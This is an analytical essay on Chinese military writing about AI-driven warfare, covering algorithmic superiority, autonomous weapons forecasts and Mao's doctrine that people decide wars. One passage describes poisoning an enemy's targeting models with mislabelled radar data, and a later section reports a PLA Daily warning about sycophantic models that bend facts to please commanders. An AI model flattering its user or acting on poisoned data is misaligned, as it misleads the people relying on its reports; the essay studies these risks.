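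In a February 2020 article for PLA Daily, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng call intelligence superiority the "key support" for winning intelligentized wars. The newspaper doesn't list the posts they hold. They never define intelligence superiority, but most of the article describes machines the PLA should build: sensors to supply data, computers to connect it, algorithms to plan with it, and weapons that receive the results. Near the end, they turn to the enemy's thinking and argue that a faster Chinese OODA loop should trap the enemy in an endless cycle of observing and adjusting, so that he never reaches a decision.

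Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, two Chinese researchers, focus more on the enemy's thinking. In their idea of "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗), which Brent Eastwood summarised in a 2019 survey for the Jamestown Foundation, a force takes the initiative by thinking faster and better than the enemy and by interfering with the enemy's understanding of the battle. In Eastwood's summary, this struggle replaces older concepts built on control of land, air and sea. That claim goes too far, because a general who knows which beach the enemy will land on still needs troops there.

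In early 2019, Li Minghai of the National Defense University argued that "algorithmic superiority" (算法优势) was becoming the leading element of superiority in war. Wang and Dotson identify him as director of the university's National Security Studies Institute, but a Taiwanese translation of their article lists him as deputy director.

Li Minghai is mainly concerned with machine reasoning, Shen and Zhang with the enemy's thinking, and Li Wei and Zhao with both. Foreign analysts disagree in much the same way. Colonel Koichiro Takagi, in *New Tech, New Concepts*, sees intelligentized warfare as centred on human cognition and says Beijing hopes to use it to gain control of Taiwan without a conventional war. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, the PLA apparently aims to adapt its whole network of forces faster than its adversary can.

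Attacks on a commander's mind don't need algorithms. Kuang Dong, writing on the same newspaper page as Li and Zhao, recommends flattering enemy commanders into arrogance, provoking them to anger and tempting them with gain. Software might help an army choose which commanders to target.

### The algorithm game

Li Minghai's best-known phrase is the "algorithm game" (算法博弈). He wrote that war was changing from a "clash of systems" to an algorithm game, and that a "digital staff" would shift decisions from human brains to AI. Wang and Dotson trace the phrase to the Chinese name for algorithmic game theory, a field that combines computer science with the study of strategic choice. They also cite An Bo, a professor who wanted to use algorithmic game theory to plan border patrols and protect infrastructure from terrorists.

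A small example shows what such a game involves. Suppose a defender has one air-defence battery and two sites, an airfield worth 6 points and a fuel depot worth 3. The attacker strikes one site and destroys it unless the battery is there. If the battery is at the airfield with probability *p*, the attacker can expect 6(1 − *p*) points from attacking the airfield and 3*p* from attacking the depot. The defender does best by making these equal:

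6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, so *p* = 2/3

The battery should be at the airfield two days in three, on days chosen at random. The attacker then expects 2 points whichever site he strikes. A computer can solve the same problem for hundreds of sites, which no staff could do by hand. But if the commander rolls dice to choose each day's site, even the best computer can't predict where the battery will be tomorrow.

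This is a problem for Li, who expected algorithmic superiority to produce fast, accurate forecasts of the battlefield. Better software can exploit an enemy who has habits, but it helps much less against one who deliberately avoids them. Li also hoped that quantum computers would produce flexible plans quickly, but while these computers may speed up some calculations, they can't supply missing facts about the enemy.

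Eastwood's survey made Li's idea known to English readers, but some of the meaning was lost in translation. For instance, Eastwood quotes a 2018 article from Xinhua, the state news agency, that lists "system intelligence is central" as a core idea of intelligentized operations. The Chinese is 制智为要, which means roughly "commanding intelligence comes first". The translation uses another meaning of 制, "system", which obscures the link with intelligence superiority.

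Translators also disagree about what Li thought algorithms could achieve. Eastwood translates his phrase as "winning before the war", while Wang and Dotson have "winning without fighting". The Taiwanese translation of Eastwood's survey gives the phrase as 未戰而先勝, "to win before fighting", which supports Eastwood's version. In that version, an army plans so well that it has in effect won before the war starts, but it may still have to fight.

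Eastwood thought the PLA deserved credit for ambition and would gain an obvious advantage if it could put these ideas into practice, but he doubted it would do so soon. Li had proposed a "cloud brain" to connect combat units to an intelligent network but gave no concrete steps towards building one, and Eastwood thought such a system might be many decades away. The "digital chief of staff" tested in 2026 suggests that the advisory part of Li's vision is coming sooner, though it is a tool for one battalion commander, far short of a system for a whole army.

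Wang and Dotson connect the algorithm game with "war control" (战争控制), the ability to raise or lower the intensity of a war to suit political aims. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* states that a war must not escalate to the point where it threatens China's survival, causes simultaneous crises at home and abroad, fundamentally harms the economy or compromises national development. Some PLA writers want to stay within such limits by controlling the enemy's choices as well as their own forces, partly by attacking the enemy's weapons and information systems. Li's forecasts would help with this if they worked.

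War control conflicts with the endless loop that Li Wei and Zhao want to create. A government can accept limits or a ceasefire only if it understands what is happening and can still give orders to its forces. If its headquarters is stuck observing and adjusting, local commanders may escalate on their own.

### How algorithms are supposed to win

A contributor to PLA Daily (March 2021) wrote that precision attacks generally have four steps: finding and identifying the target, tracking it, striking it and assessing the damage. He expected AI to help first with finding, by matching sensor data with public information on the internet, recognising people by their physical features and predicting where they would go. As evidence, he claimed that American forces had found Osama bin Laden in 2011 through big-data analysis. The usual account gives more credit to analysts who spent years tracing one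 of bin Laden's couriers.

Detecting aircraft that fly with their radars switched off is a better example. Zhao Guolin and two co-authors, writing in PLA Daily in 2020, propose recording the normal pattern of radio, television and satellite signals over an area in peacetime. Software would then look for small disturbances in that pattern, which might reveal an aircraft that was sending no signals. People would struggle to do this because it requires comparing enormous numbers of signals.

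Algorithms are also meant to speed up planning. Li Wei and Zhao want them to find links among enemy units, weapons and movements that nobody could work out by logic alone. But some of those links will be coincidences. If software tests 1,000 signs that are unrelated to enemy attacks, and accepts any with a correlation that chance would produce one time in twenty, it will accept about 50 false warning signs.

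A third advantage is coordination. CSBA, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese strategists expect crewed "mothership" fighters to direct autonomous drones, and swarms of drones to overwhelm the enemy with their numbers. In PLA Daily in November 2026, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng proposed a way to control so many machines. Officers would write the rules of engagement, the limits of each machine's authority and the methods of cooperation in advance. Each machine would act as a "micro decision centre" within those rules, without waiting for orders from the chain of command.

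### A missile battery against hidden launchers

A single engagement shows how much a force can gain from better software. Suppose a coastal battery has eight missiles and is hunting 20 enemy rocket launchers hidden among similar-looking lorries. The battery's drones see 12 of the launchers. Each missile has a three-in-four chance of destroying its target.

With old software, the battery identifies six of those 12 launchers but mistakes six lorries for launchers. On average, it fires four of its eight missiles at lorries, and the other four destroy three launchers. With better software, it identifies ten launchers and mistakes no lorries for launchers, so it fires all eight missiles at launchers and destroys six on average.

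| Situation | Launchers identified | False targets | Launchers destroyed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Better software | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Perfect software | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Perfect software, drones jammed | 4 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Better software, ten good decoys | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Better software lets the battery do twice the damage with the same number of missiles. Perfect software adds nothing further because the battery runs out of missiles. Even with unlimited missiles, it could destroy at most 12 of the 20 launchers, because its drones never detected the other eight.

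In the fourth case, the enemy jams the drones' radio links, and reports of only four launchers get through. The battery fires two missiles at each, and even perfect software achieves little more than the old software did without jamming. Software also helps with the last step, damage assessment. If the drones could confirm each hit before the battery fired again, the battery would need about five missiles instead of eight for the same result.

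Good decoys can wipe out the advantage. If the enemy sets up ten decoys that the better software can't tell from launchers, half the missiles go to waste again, and the battery is back to destroying three.

According to the July 2021 PLA Daily article on drone warfare, a force fighting unmanned systems has a fairly wide choice of advanced and simple tools, including traditional air defence. An enemy with poor algorithms could therefore still use guns or jammers to limit what good algorithms achieve.

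### Spoiling the enemy's models

Besides using decoys to fool a model while it is working, an enemy can "poison" the data it learns from. Suppose a navy fits some of its tankers with reflectors that make them look like destroyers on radar. If the other side records those signals for a year and labels them "destroyer", software trained on them may later send missiles at the tankers. This works only if the other side collects the data and nobody checks the labels against photographs.

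PLA writers have treated this as a danger to their own forces for years. In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily warned that algorithms built on big data were still fragile when the data was "poisonous", and that breaking into an enemy's systems was normal in war. He added that several AI systems on one battlefield could make conditions more complicated and cause accidents. Sheng, Liang and Song worry about a chain reaction, in which one corrupted model passes its mistakes to others through automated decisions.

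Chang Chih-wei, writing in a Taiwanese navy journal, considers using such attacks against the PLA. He describes Chinese AI systems for war games that can fill gaps in a picture of the battlefield, and he fears that they could reveal forces Taiwan's navy had hidden and predict its plans. His proposed responses include polluting the systems' data and deceiving them with false movements. A smaller navy might therefore not need a better algorithm if it can ruin the larger navy's data.

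Sheng, Liang and Song suggest spreading systems out so that one failure doesn't stop the rest, and using monitoring software to detect and isolate problems. They would also have a system pass a decision to a person when it had low confidence in its answer. But a model can be very confident and still wrong, especially when an enemy has designed a decoy to fool it. An enemy could also flood the system with ambiguous signals, so that it kept referring decisions to officers and lost the speed the PLA built it for.

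### Can an algorithmic lead be decisive?

In May 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that capabilities derived from data, models and algorithms would embody the "ultimate showdown" of human intelligence. A lead in these capabilities can decide a war only if it lasts long enough. A trained model is a computer file, so a spy who copies it gets most of its value. The enemy still needs suitable computers to run the copy, but doesn't have to repeat the training. The enemy can also test decoys against the copy in private until one fools it.

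Sheng, Liang and Song accept that the technology spreads easily, although they raise this as a danger of misuse. They also give the best Chinese reply, which is that no preset advantage lasts, so a force must keep improving during the war. If the PLA updated its models every week, a stolen copy would soon be out of date. In 2019 Li Minghai emphasised accurate forecasts and victory before battle, whereas Sheng, Liang and Song, in their 2026 article, give the advantage to whoever learns faster once the fighting has started.

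Suppose one side's software identifies 60 per cent of targets at the start of a war and improves by five percentage points a week. The other side starts at 75 per cent and gains two points a week. The faster learner takes the lead when

60 + 5*t* > 75 + 2*t*

or after five weeks. In a three-week war, it would never catch up. Faster learning therefore matters most in the long wars that many theorists of machine-speed combat don't expect. The three authors write that in a long war the strong will grow stronger and the weak weaker, but this needn't happen either. Software that already identifies 95 per cent of targets has little room left to improve.

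Their proposals also conflict with each other. They want systems to keep learning in combat, but they also want every system to pass stability tests before use. If those tests took three weeks, the PLA couldn't safely update a model every week. Skipping the tests would make it easier for an enemy to poison the model by choosing which signals and decoys it sees.

Wartime data is also scarce. Navies keep some radar settings secret until war, so software trained on peacetime signals may not recognise an enemy ship that switches to them on the first day. Zhao Guolin and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that past experience applied poorly to electronic warfare, and they proposed systems that would learn from unknown signals during the fighting and tolerate some mistakes. This is reasonable if the force survives its first mistakes. Exercises can expose some of those mistakes in advance, but they can't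 reproduce a setting that the enemy has never used in public.

PLA Daily usually recommends relying on the commander in unfamiliar situations. A PLA Daily article of 3 December 2026 again leaves complex situations and final responsibility to people. On this view, better algorithms give a large advantage, but a poor commander can waste it.

Jia and Wang expect AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence but leave nuclear deterrence intact. If they are right, nuclear deterrence would limit what a country could win through intelligence superiority. A country might find and destroy every launcher on a coast, but it would still have to stop before the losing side decided to use nuclear weapons.

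## Forecasts of war between machines

Some Chinese authors expect soldiers to leave the battlefield. On 25 October 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state-owned arms company Norinco, told the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." The American analyst Gregory Allen, a guest at the forum, reported the speech in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

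Zeng expected lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, to be common by 2025. He compared the machines of earlier wars to a hand and AI to a brain. He also thought an "AI cluster" might come to dominate command in place of people. Allen notes that Zeng didn't elaborate, so it is unclear who would give the cluster its orders.

### Stages of withdrawal

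Li Fenglei and three co-authors published a fuller forecast the same year. Li works at the Third Institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker. According to Iida, Li expects "machine-led warfare", in which machines fight at the front while people move to the rear, decide strategy and command campaigns. For example, a general might decide to seize a port and choose which of its defences to attack first, and machines would then scout, jam and shoot.

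*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) summarises a 2021 book by Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng that divides the change into three phases. In the "germinating" phase, which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine jobs such as analysing intelligence. In the "developed" phase, around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms increasingly fight without a commander in the loop. In the "mature" phase, which has no date, AGI takes charge of whole formations and decides on its own how to design and conduct operations.

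Hu and Sun therefore expect roughly what Zeng did, but around 2050 instead of by 2025. Their last phase also goes further than Li Fenglei's forecast, because machines design operations, which Li leaves to people.

Li Minghai went further in January 2019, writing that if neural networks kept improving, AI might deepen its self-awareness and make strategic decisions without human involvement. Most of the writers Iida surveyed would leave the final say on such decisions to people.

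Iida traces part of this disagreement to different guesses about how AI will develop. Writers who think it will soon match or surpass human intelligence foresee a completely new kind of war, while those who expect slow progress, with AI remaining an assistant, foresee a better version of informatized war. The dispute is therefore partly about computer science, which few of the officers involved are likely to know well.

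### Why machines would replace soldiers

Part of the argument is about speed, as it was for Chen Hanghui, but much of the rest is about money. An aircraft without a pilot needs no pressurised cockpit, and its operators need less training. If it is fully autonomous, the air force can copy the software from one aircraft to the next. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Chinese authors think these savings will push every army towards unmanned weapons.

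Removing the pilot does not by itself make an aircraft cheap. The Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, cost over $100 million, more than many fighters. Drones are cheap mainly when they are small, fly short distances and don't have to come back, and drones like that can't do a bomber's job.

Small drones have the advantage of numbers. Lan Shunzheng, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Yuanwang, expects 3D printing to make them cheap enough for swarms of hundreds or even thousands. Some would scout, some would jam radars and some would attack, and the swarm could carry on after losing some of its drones. Lan also sees swarms as a way to make the enemy spend heavily on defence.

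Cheap machines can favour either the attacker or the defender, depending on who uses them against expensive ones. If an attacker sends 100 drones at $30,000 each, the swarm costs $3 million. A defender who shoots down every one with a $1 million missile spends $100 million, and one who has only 60 missiles will let at least 40 drones through. But if two interceptor drones at $5,000 each can stop one attacking drone, the defender can stop the whole swarm for $1 million, a third of what the attacker spent.

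Commanders can also take risks with machines that they wouldn't take with people. An article in China National Defense Daily, which Iida summarises, gives the example of early-warning aircraft, the large crewed planes that watch for enemy ships and aircraft. Losing one would badly damage a fleet's ability to follow the battle, so drones could go ahead of it and search more dangerous waters. Other Chinese authors point out that machines can work in extreme heat, without oxygen or among radioactive debris, and that they don't get frightened, tired or angry.

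Some authors expect armies to adopt these weapons even if they distrust them. The PLA Daily contributor who warned in May 2020 about fading human supervision called military AI a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two sides would both do better by holding back, but neither dares to because the other might not. He thought no great power would risk falling behind, even while its AI was still too weak for anyone to guarantee that it would behave predictably.

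### Would fewer deaths mean more wars?

In a 2018 work that Puranen and Kukkola cite, Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University argues that autonomous weapons will make war less expensive and less politically damaging, and so make governments more willing to fight. He expects powers with advanced AI to use force more often against weaker opponents. He also thinks limited wars between great powers could break out, fought mainly by robots at sea or in deserts, far from cities. He believes the two sides would find escalation easier to control because few people would die.

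Other Chinese authors treat the lower threshold for war as a danger. Iida cites two PLA Daily articles, from 2018 and 2019, which raise the possibility that leaders will go to war more easily if they expect fewer casualties. A Chinese official made the same point privately to Allen. Zhao Xiangang, who co-wrote the 2019 article, appears to be the same Zhao who later co-wrote a piece for the Chinese navy's newspaper on the advantages of unmanned forces.

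Simple arithmetic supports the worry that machines could make war more likely. If a government values a disputed reef at 100 points and has an even chance of winning it, fighting for it is worth 50 points on average. If the war would bring losses worth 60 points, mostly in soldiers' lives, the government stays out. If machines reduce those losses to 30, it fights. The other government may well reach the same conclusion. Lower losses also make it easier to keep fighting, since each further month does less harm to one's own side.

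An incident in June 2019 partly supports both Pang and his critics. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to bomb Iran in return, then called off the attack because, he said, it might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander claimed that his forces could also have hit a crewed American plane nearby but chose not to. On this account, Iran was more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed plane, and the United States was more willing to call off its attack because no crew had been lost.

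### How would a war between machines end?

In most wars, one side stops because it can't go on or because it has suffered more than the prize is worth. Losing machines adds much less to that suffering than losing people does. Some Chinese authors would attack the enemy's will directly. Li Yi, whom Iida cites, wants to end resistance by weakening enemy commanders' will to fight and their ability to make decisions. That might end a war, but it doesn't explain why a government would give up merely because it had lost its machines.

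One side could run out of machines. Suppose each side loses 150 drones a day. If the weaker side starts with 1,000 and builds 100 a day, its stock shrinks by 50 a day and is gone after 20 days. The stronger side builds 200 a day and never runs out. The outcome then depends on production, which gives each side a reason to bomb the other's factories. Factories employ people and are usually in or near towns, so a war that began between robots in a desert would strongly tend to spread.

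Even if neither side bombed a factory, the weaker one would have to decide what to do on the twenty-first day. It could surrender because its soldiers and cities no longer had any protection. In that case, the threat to people would end the war, and the fighting between machines would only have determined which side could make that threat. The weaker side could also send in its soldiers, or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it had any.

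The Greek historian Herodotus describes an attempt to settle a war by a limited contest. In about 546 BC, Sparta and Argos sent their armies home and let 300 champions from each side fight over a piece of land. Two Argives and one Spartan survived. Argos claimed victory because it had more survivors, while Sparta claimed it because its man had stayed on the field when the Argives ran home with the news. The armies then came back and fought a full battle. The result of a contest between machines would likewise hold only if the loser preferred accepting it to fighting on.

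Pang's remote robot war is most plausible where few people live and little is at stake. Puranen and Kukkola write that China's current strategic guidelines point the PLA towards Taiwan and the South China Sea. An uninhabited reef in the South China Sea fits Pang's description, but Taiwan has about 23 million people, and a government that wanted to rule them would still have to control its cities after the fighting between machines ended.

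Chinese plans for unmanned weapons also include human targets. The PLA Daily contributor of May 2020 imagined AI systems rapidly picking out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and an American carrier has several thousand people on board. In February 2020, three other contributors to the newspaper had suggested that tiny drones carrying explosives could assassinate people more cheaply and accurately than missiles or special forces. Zeng's statement that no people would be fighting does not mean that no people would die. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu even ask whether unmanned war is still war.

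To end a war, someone would also have to order the machines to stop. In the future Li Fenglei describes, people still decide strategy and could agree to a ceasefire, but the order would have to reach every swarm. The ability to keep fighting while the enemy jams its radio helps a swarm early in a war, but it also means the swarm may fight on for hours after a ceasefire. If AI made strategic decisions as well, as Li Minghai imagined, people might have to persuade it that the war was lost.

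Diplomacy has done little about this so far. In April 2018 China told the United Nations that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but Allen considered China's definition of these weapons so narrow that the ban would be useless. Among other things, the definition covered only weapons that could not be stopped once started. An army could avoid such a ban by fitting an off switch, even one that might fail under jamming.

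### What Norinco's system does

Six years after Zeng's speech, Norinco displayed an Intelligent Precision Strike System at the November 2024 air show in Zhuhai. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that the PLA had tried it in an exercise. In a video at its stand, Norinco claimed that the system did almost everything autonomously except give the command to fire.

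| Step | Who does it, according to Norinco |
|---|---|
| Send out drones | The system |
| Model the battlefield from their data | The system |
| Track targets | The system |
| Draw up strike plans | The system |
| Pass firing information to the weapons | The system |
| Give the command to fire | People |
| Carry out follow-up strikes | The system, apparently after a person's command |

The system is much closer to Hu and Sun's first phase than to a battlefield without people. It has a human in the loop and mainly replaces the staff who study drone footage, mark maps and match guns to targets. Defense One mentions nothing that would replace the soldiers who drive, load and repair the launchers. Those soldiers would still be within range of the enemy.

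The remaining human step, giving permission to fire, is probably also the easiest to automate, because the software has already chosen a target, assigned a weapon and sent it the coordinates. Norinco could automate it quickly if the PLA wanted. It is harder to know whether the earlier steps are reliable enough to do without the officer, who may be the only person to notice that the "rocket launcher" on the screen is a fuel lorry. A sales video can't establish that reliability, and an exercise can test it only partly, because the troops playing the enemy may not jam and deceive as hard as a real enemy would.

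Zeng's date looks too early, at least for his own company's system. His forecast was more accurate if "autonomous weapon" includes smaller machines advertised as autonomous. By the time of Allen's report, the Chinese company Ziyan had sold the United Arab Emirates a 38-kilogram armed helicopter drone, the Blowfish A2, which Ziyan's website described as carrying out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously. But customers can't easily tell from such a description whether a person still approves each shot.

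Zeng and Li Fenglei, the two main forecasters of machine-led war, both worked for companies that make the weapons. Norinco was China's third-largest defence company by revenue when Zeng gave his speech, and the ninth-largest in the world. Calling autonomous weapons "inevitable" is useful to a firm that hopes to sell them, just as Husain's forecast of hyperwar suited SparkCognition. Wu Mingxi, another defence-industry scientist, published a book on intelligentized war in 2020. Its subtitle, AI军事畅想 (roughly "imagining military AI"), is more modest than "inevitable".

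Commercial interest can't explain all of the enthusiasm. Pang and Li Minghai teach at a military university. Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" in his report to the Party congress of October 2022, according to the English translator of *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024). Two years before the congress, Iida had found no sign that the PLA was forming new units or deploying weapons specifically for intelligentized war. Xi's call gave the arms companies a customer that had been told to buy, but it set no date for removing soldiers from the battlefield.

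## Mao's rule that people decide wars, applied to AI

In his 1938 lectures "On Protracted War", Mao Zedong said that weapons matter in war but people decide it. This is one of the most quoted ideas in Chinese military thought, and it fits badly with forecasts of war without soldiers. It is still central to PLA theory, so officers who want machines to do more of the fighting and planning have to explain how that agrees with Mao's idea.

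### A theory for a poorly armed army

Japan invaded China in July 1937 with more aircraft, tanks and artillery than China could match. Some Chinese concluded that their country was bound to lose, while others hoped for a quick rescue. In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao describes people who said during the battle of Shanghai that the Soviet Union would send troops if China could fight for three months. After a Chinese victory at Taierzhuang in the spring of 1938, some wanted to abandon the strategy of a long war and treat the next campaign as nearly decisive.

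Mao thought China could win, but only slowly. Japan's army was stronger but had to spread out as it advanced. If 2,000 Japanese soldiers guard 200 kilometres of railway, they have ten men for each kilometre, and 100 guerrillas with old rifles outnumber the guards wherever they attack. Mao cared so much about popular support because the guerrillas needed villagers to hide them and to report where the patrols were.

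In the best-known passage, from *Quotations from Chairman Mao Tse-tung*, Mao says that "it is people, not things, that are decisive" (reproduced on the quotations website Kwize). He called weapons important, but argued that morale is part of a country's strength and that people have to wield its military and economic power.

The wars that followed only partly support Mao's rule. Japan failed to subdue China in eight years, but American and Soviet forces, with weapons China didn't have, did much to defeat Japan. In Korea in late 1950, lightly armed Chinese troops drove an American-led army back from the Chinese border. The next year, that army's artillery and aircraft killed Chinese soldiers in enormous numbers and stopped their advance.

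Mao's rule also gave the Communist Party a military role. If conviction wins wars, the political officers who build it matter as much as the officers who direct the fighting. Lin Biao, then defence minister, made this case in a September 1965 essay (Marxists Internet Archive, 1965). He called politics "the soul of everything" and political work the army's lifeline, though he added that the army must keep improving its weapons. As one example, he cited a group of Japanese who formed anti-war leagues in China after the Communists had "politically awakened" them, then helped to break up their own army.

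China had exploded its first atomic bomb eleven months before Lin's essay. Its leaders said people were decisive, but they also assigned some of their best scientists to build the most powerful weapon available.

### "Technology determines tactics"

The PLA has another saying, "technology determines tactics", which seems to contradict Mao's rule. In *'Technology Determines Tactics'* (2011), Dennis Blasko, a retired American army officer who served as an attaché in China, explains how the two fit together by contrasting the PLA with the American military. The United States has the industry to think of a way of fighting and then build the weapons for it, whereas the PLA mostly developed tactics to suit the weapons it already had and the people who had to operate and maintain them.

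The saying applies to tactics but not necessarily to strategy. In an earlier paper, *Does Doctrine Drive Technology or Does Technology Drive Doctrine?*, Blasko (2010) writes that the PLA still based its overall military strategy on People's War, Mao's doctrine of fighting with the population's support, which puts strategy above technology.

Blasko's example is the DF-21D anti-carrier missile. To use it, the PLA would have to find a moving ship up to 1,500 kilometres away, decide to attack and get the target's position to the launchers in time. In January 2011 an American admiral said that, to his knowledge, China had never tested the missile over water against a moving target. Blasko suggested that the missile might be more useful as a deception. If American commanders believed it worked, they might spend heavily on defence against ballistic missiles and neglect defence against the cruise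 missiles China already had. The DF-21D was more than a bluff, since China later put it into service, but Blasko's idea shows how a strategist could use a weapon to influence an enemy's decisions before the weapon worked.

The June 2019 PLA Daily article on how forms of war change calls a change in the quality of equipment "decisive", then quotes Mao's 1938 warning that an army which can't predict war will only chase it in circles. These claims are compatible if equipment determines the kind of war and people determine who wins it. In 1914, for instance, machine guns made infantry charges disastrous for every army in Europe but did not determine which side would win.

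AI makes this division harder to keep. Software that ranks possible landing sites helps a general choose where to land an army, whereas a rifle only limits what a captain can do with his company. If technology determines tactics and also drafts the strategy, people have less left to decide.

### The New Year's Eve article

On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily published an article arguing that AI can't replace human commanders. *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a South China Morning Post report published in The Star, describes the article's reasons in English.

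One reason to keep an officer in charge is accountability, since a machine can't take responsibility for a decision or reflect on what it did. If software orders a strike on a hospital, no court can punish the software. This is a good reason, but it doesn't show that the officer will win. Accountability helps the army fight only if fear of blame makes him check decisions more carefully, which he can do only if he has time.

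Adaptability has more to do with winning. According to the article, a human commander can respond to changes and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays inside "predefined algorithmic boundaries" and rarely does anything original. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, similarly says that PLA simulations lack the chaos of real combat, so plans based on them might fail against unexpected tactics. But the claim about originality was already doubtful in 2016, when AlphaGo found tactics that human players had missed. It also describes the software of the time, and a doctrine that depends on that software's limits would no longer hold if AI overcame them. In a survey for NDU Press (2025), Takagi found PLA authors who accept that current AI can't fully replace people but expect its role in decisions to grow in phases. In the first phase, a commander might ask a language model trained on ancient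 wars which of them resembled his own.

The author's remaining reason is that AI is a "black box": people can't see how it reached an answer. A human commander has final say so that he can catch its errors, but he may not recognize them if he can't follow its reasoning. People can't fully explain their own hunches either, but a general can question a colonel and has probably seen how the colonel's earlier hunches turned out. A new model has no such record in war.

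The author prefers that "humans plan and AI executes", but he also wants machines to suggest courses of action, which is part of planning. If a system offers three plans and the commander picks one, he has made a real choice, but he may never learn of a fourth plan that the system left out.

Not all contributors to PLA Daily are this reassuring. In May 2021 one wrote that decisions based only on a commander's experience already looked "dull and slow". Still, most who discuss the question favour leaving the decision to the commander. Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, searched the newspaper for articles that explicitly leave the final decision or the responsibility to a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. All coverage of AI grew too, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles containing such statements rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The count measures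 how often certain phrases appear, but it shows that editors kept printing the message as their interest in AI grew.

This principle is also government policy. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said human primacy must be upheld in military AI. He was answering a question about American operations against Venezuela and Iran, so invoking the principle was also a convenient way to criticise Washington.

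### Models that agree too easily

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned about "AI sycophancy", or models that bend facts to please the user. Liu reports that the author blamed how engineers train models, including the use of human feedback. To train a model with human feedback, people rate its answers, and engineers adjust it to produce more of the kind that score well. People often give higher scores to answers they agree with, so the model becomes more agreeable as well as more helpful.

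The author warned that such a model could enclose a commander in an "information cocoon", where he sees only what supports his existing opinion. A small calculation shows the damage. A commander thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the enemy will land in the north, and he asks for a second opinion. An honest adviser would agree with him 80 per cent of the time if he was right and 30 per cent of the time if he was wrong. After hearing the adviser agree, the commander should raise his estimate to

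(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%

A sycophantic model would agree 95 per cent of the time in either case, so its agreement gives no evidence and the commander's estimate should stay at 60 per cent. If he mistakes the model for an honest adviser, he will raise it to 80 per cent anyway and may leave too few troops in the south.

A summary by the Russian news service Sputnik Arabic (2026) lists the remedies. For sensitive tasks, a system should show its main assumptions, the evidence against its answer, the alternatives and the level of risk. The army should compare the answers of different models and have people review them. It should also improve the algorithms, tighten supervision and train its personnel to think critically about the output.

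Showing the contrary evidence is probably the most useful of these, because it gives the commander something specific to argue with. Comparing models is less reliable. If three models each have an independent 30 per cent chance of endorsing a commander's mistake, all three will endorse it in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. But models trained in similar ways may all endorse the same mistake. Human review is also weak if the commander does it, since his own bias caused the problem. The reviewer should be somebody else, preferably somebody whose promotion does not depend on him.

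Ten months before the PLA's warning, Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in The Hague, recommended better design and better training for the same problem in a study presented in the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025). The warning complicates the argument of the New Year's Eve article, which relies on human judgment to correct the machine's errors. If the model adapts to its user, human misjudgment can cause those errors.

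### Which people?

Chinese authors have several ways to keep Mao's rule while giving machines more of the work. The simplest is to say that people set the aims, as Li Fenglei does in his forecast of machine-led war. This leaves people an important job, but governments on both sides of a war set aims. Setting them therefore helps explain who wins only if one government chooses more wisely than the other.

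Another answer is that people design the algorithms, so a victory by machines is really a victory by their designers. Jia Yushu, a philosopher of technology at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, examines this idea more critically than most in *现代化战争中的人和装备* (2020), an essay on people and equipment in modern war. He complains that authors repeat that "people" are decisive without saying which people, and he considers three groups.

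In the age of blades, the people who used weapons were decisive. Jia Yushu gives the example of Guan Yu, a general of around AD 200 who, in legend, fought with a crescent-bladed pole weapon that nobody else could handle. But Guan Yu would have swapped the blade for a machine gun if offered one, and his years of practice would have stopped mattering. Jia Yushu thinks intelligentized war will eliminate operators first.

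After gunpowder arrived, the designers put more and more knowledge into weapons, but they didn't fight, so he doesn't count them as decisive in that period either. The owners of weapons can raise armies and start wars, but every war has owners on both sides, so in his view the result depends on what each of them owns. He concludes that the "people" the doctrine calls decisive don't correspond to any actual group.

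Jia Yushu describes weapons as human reason in physical form, containing the work of everyone who made them possible, including Einstein. So he thinks believing that weapons decide wars doesn't mean denying the importance of the human mind. He writes that in modern war the leading role has moved from the people who use equipment to those who conceive and design it, and is now passing to the equipment itself.

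If weapons count as people because people made them, Mao's rule can never be wrong. It would hold whether brave peasants or an atomic bomb won the war. Mao was contrasting people with things, and this argument keeps his wording but removes that contrast.

A more modest version of the rule does have content, because an army could act on it and find out whether it helped. If the decisive people now work in laboratories, an army should compete for programmers and treat them well. Jia Yushu draws a similar conclusion. He expects soldiers to move from fighting wars to designing them, while the military's civilian staff design the equipment, and he objects to treating those civilians as mere service personnel.

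But this version reverses what made Mao's theory attractive in 1938. Mao told a poor country that it could beat a better-armed one because it had plenty of people willing to fight a long war. Good AI researchers are scarce and need expensive computers, so a rule that victory goes to the side with the best laboratories favours rich countries. The rule might suit China in 2026, but it would have implied that China could not win in 1938.

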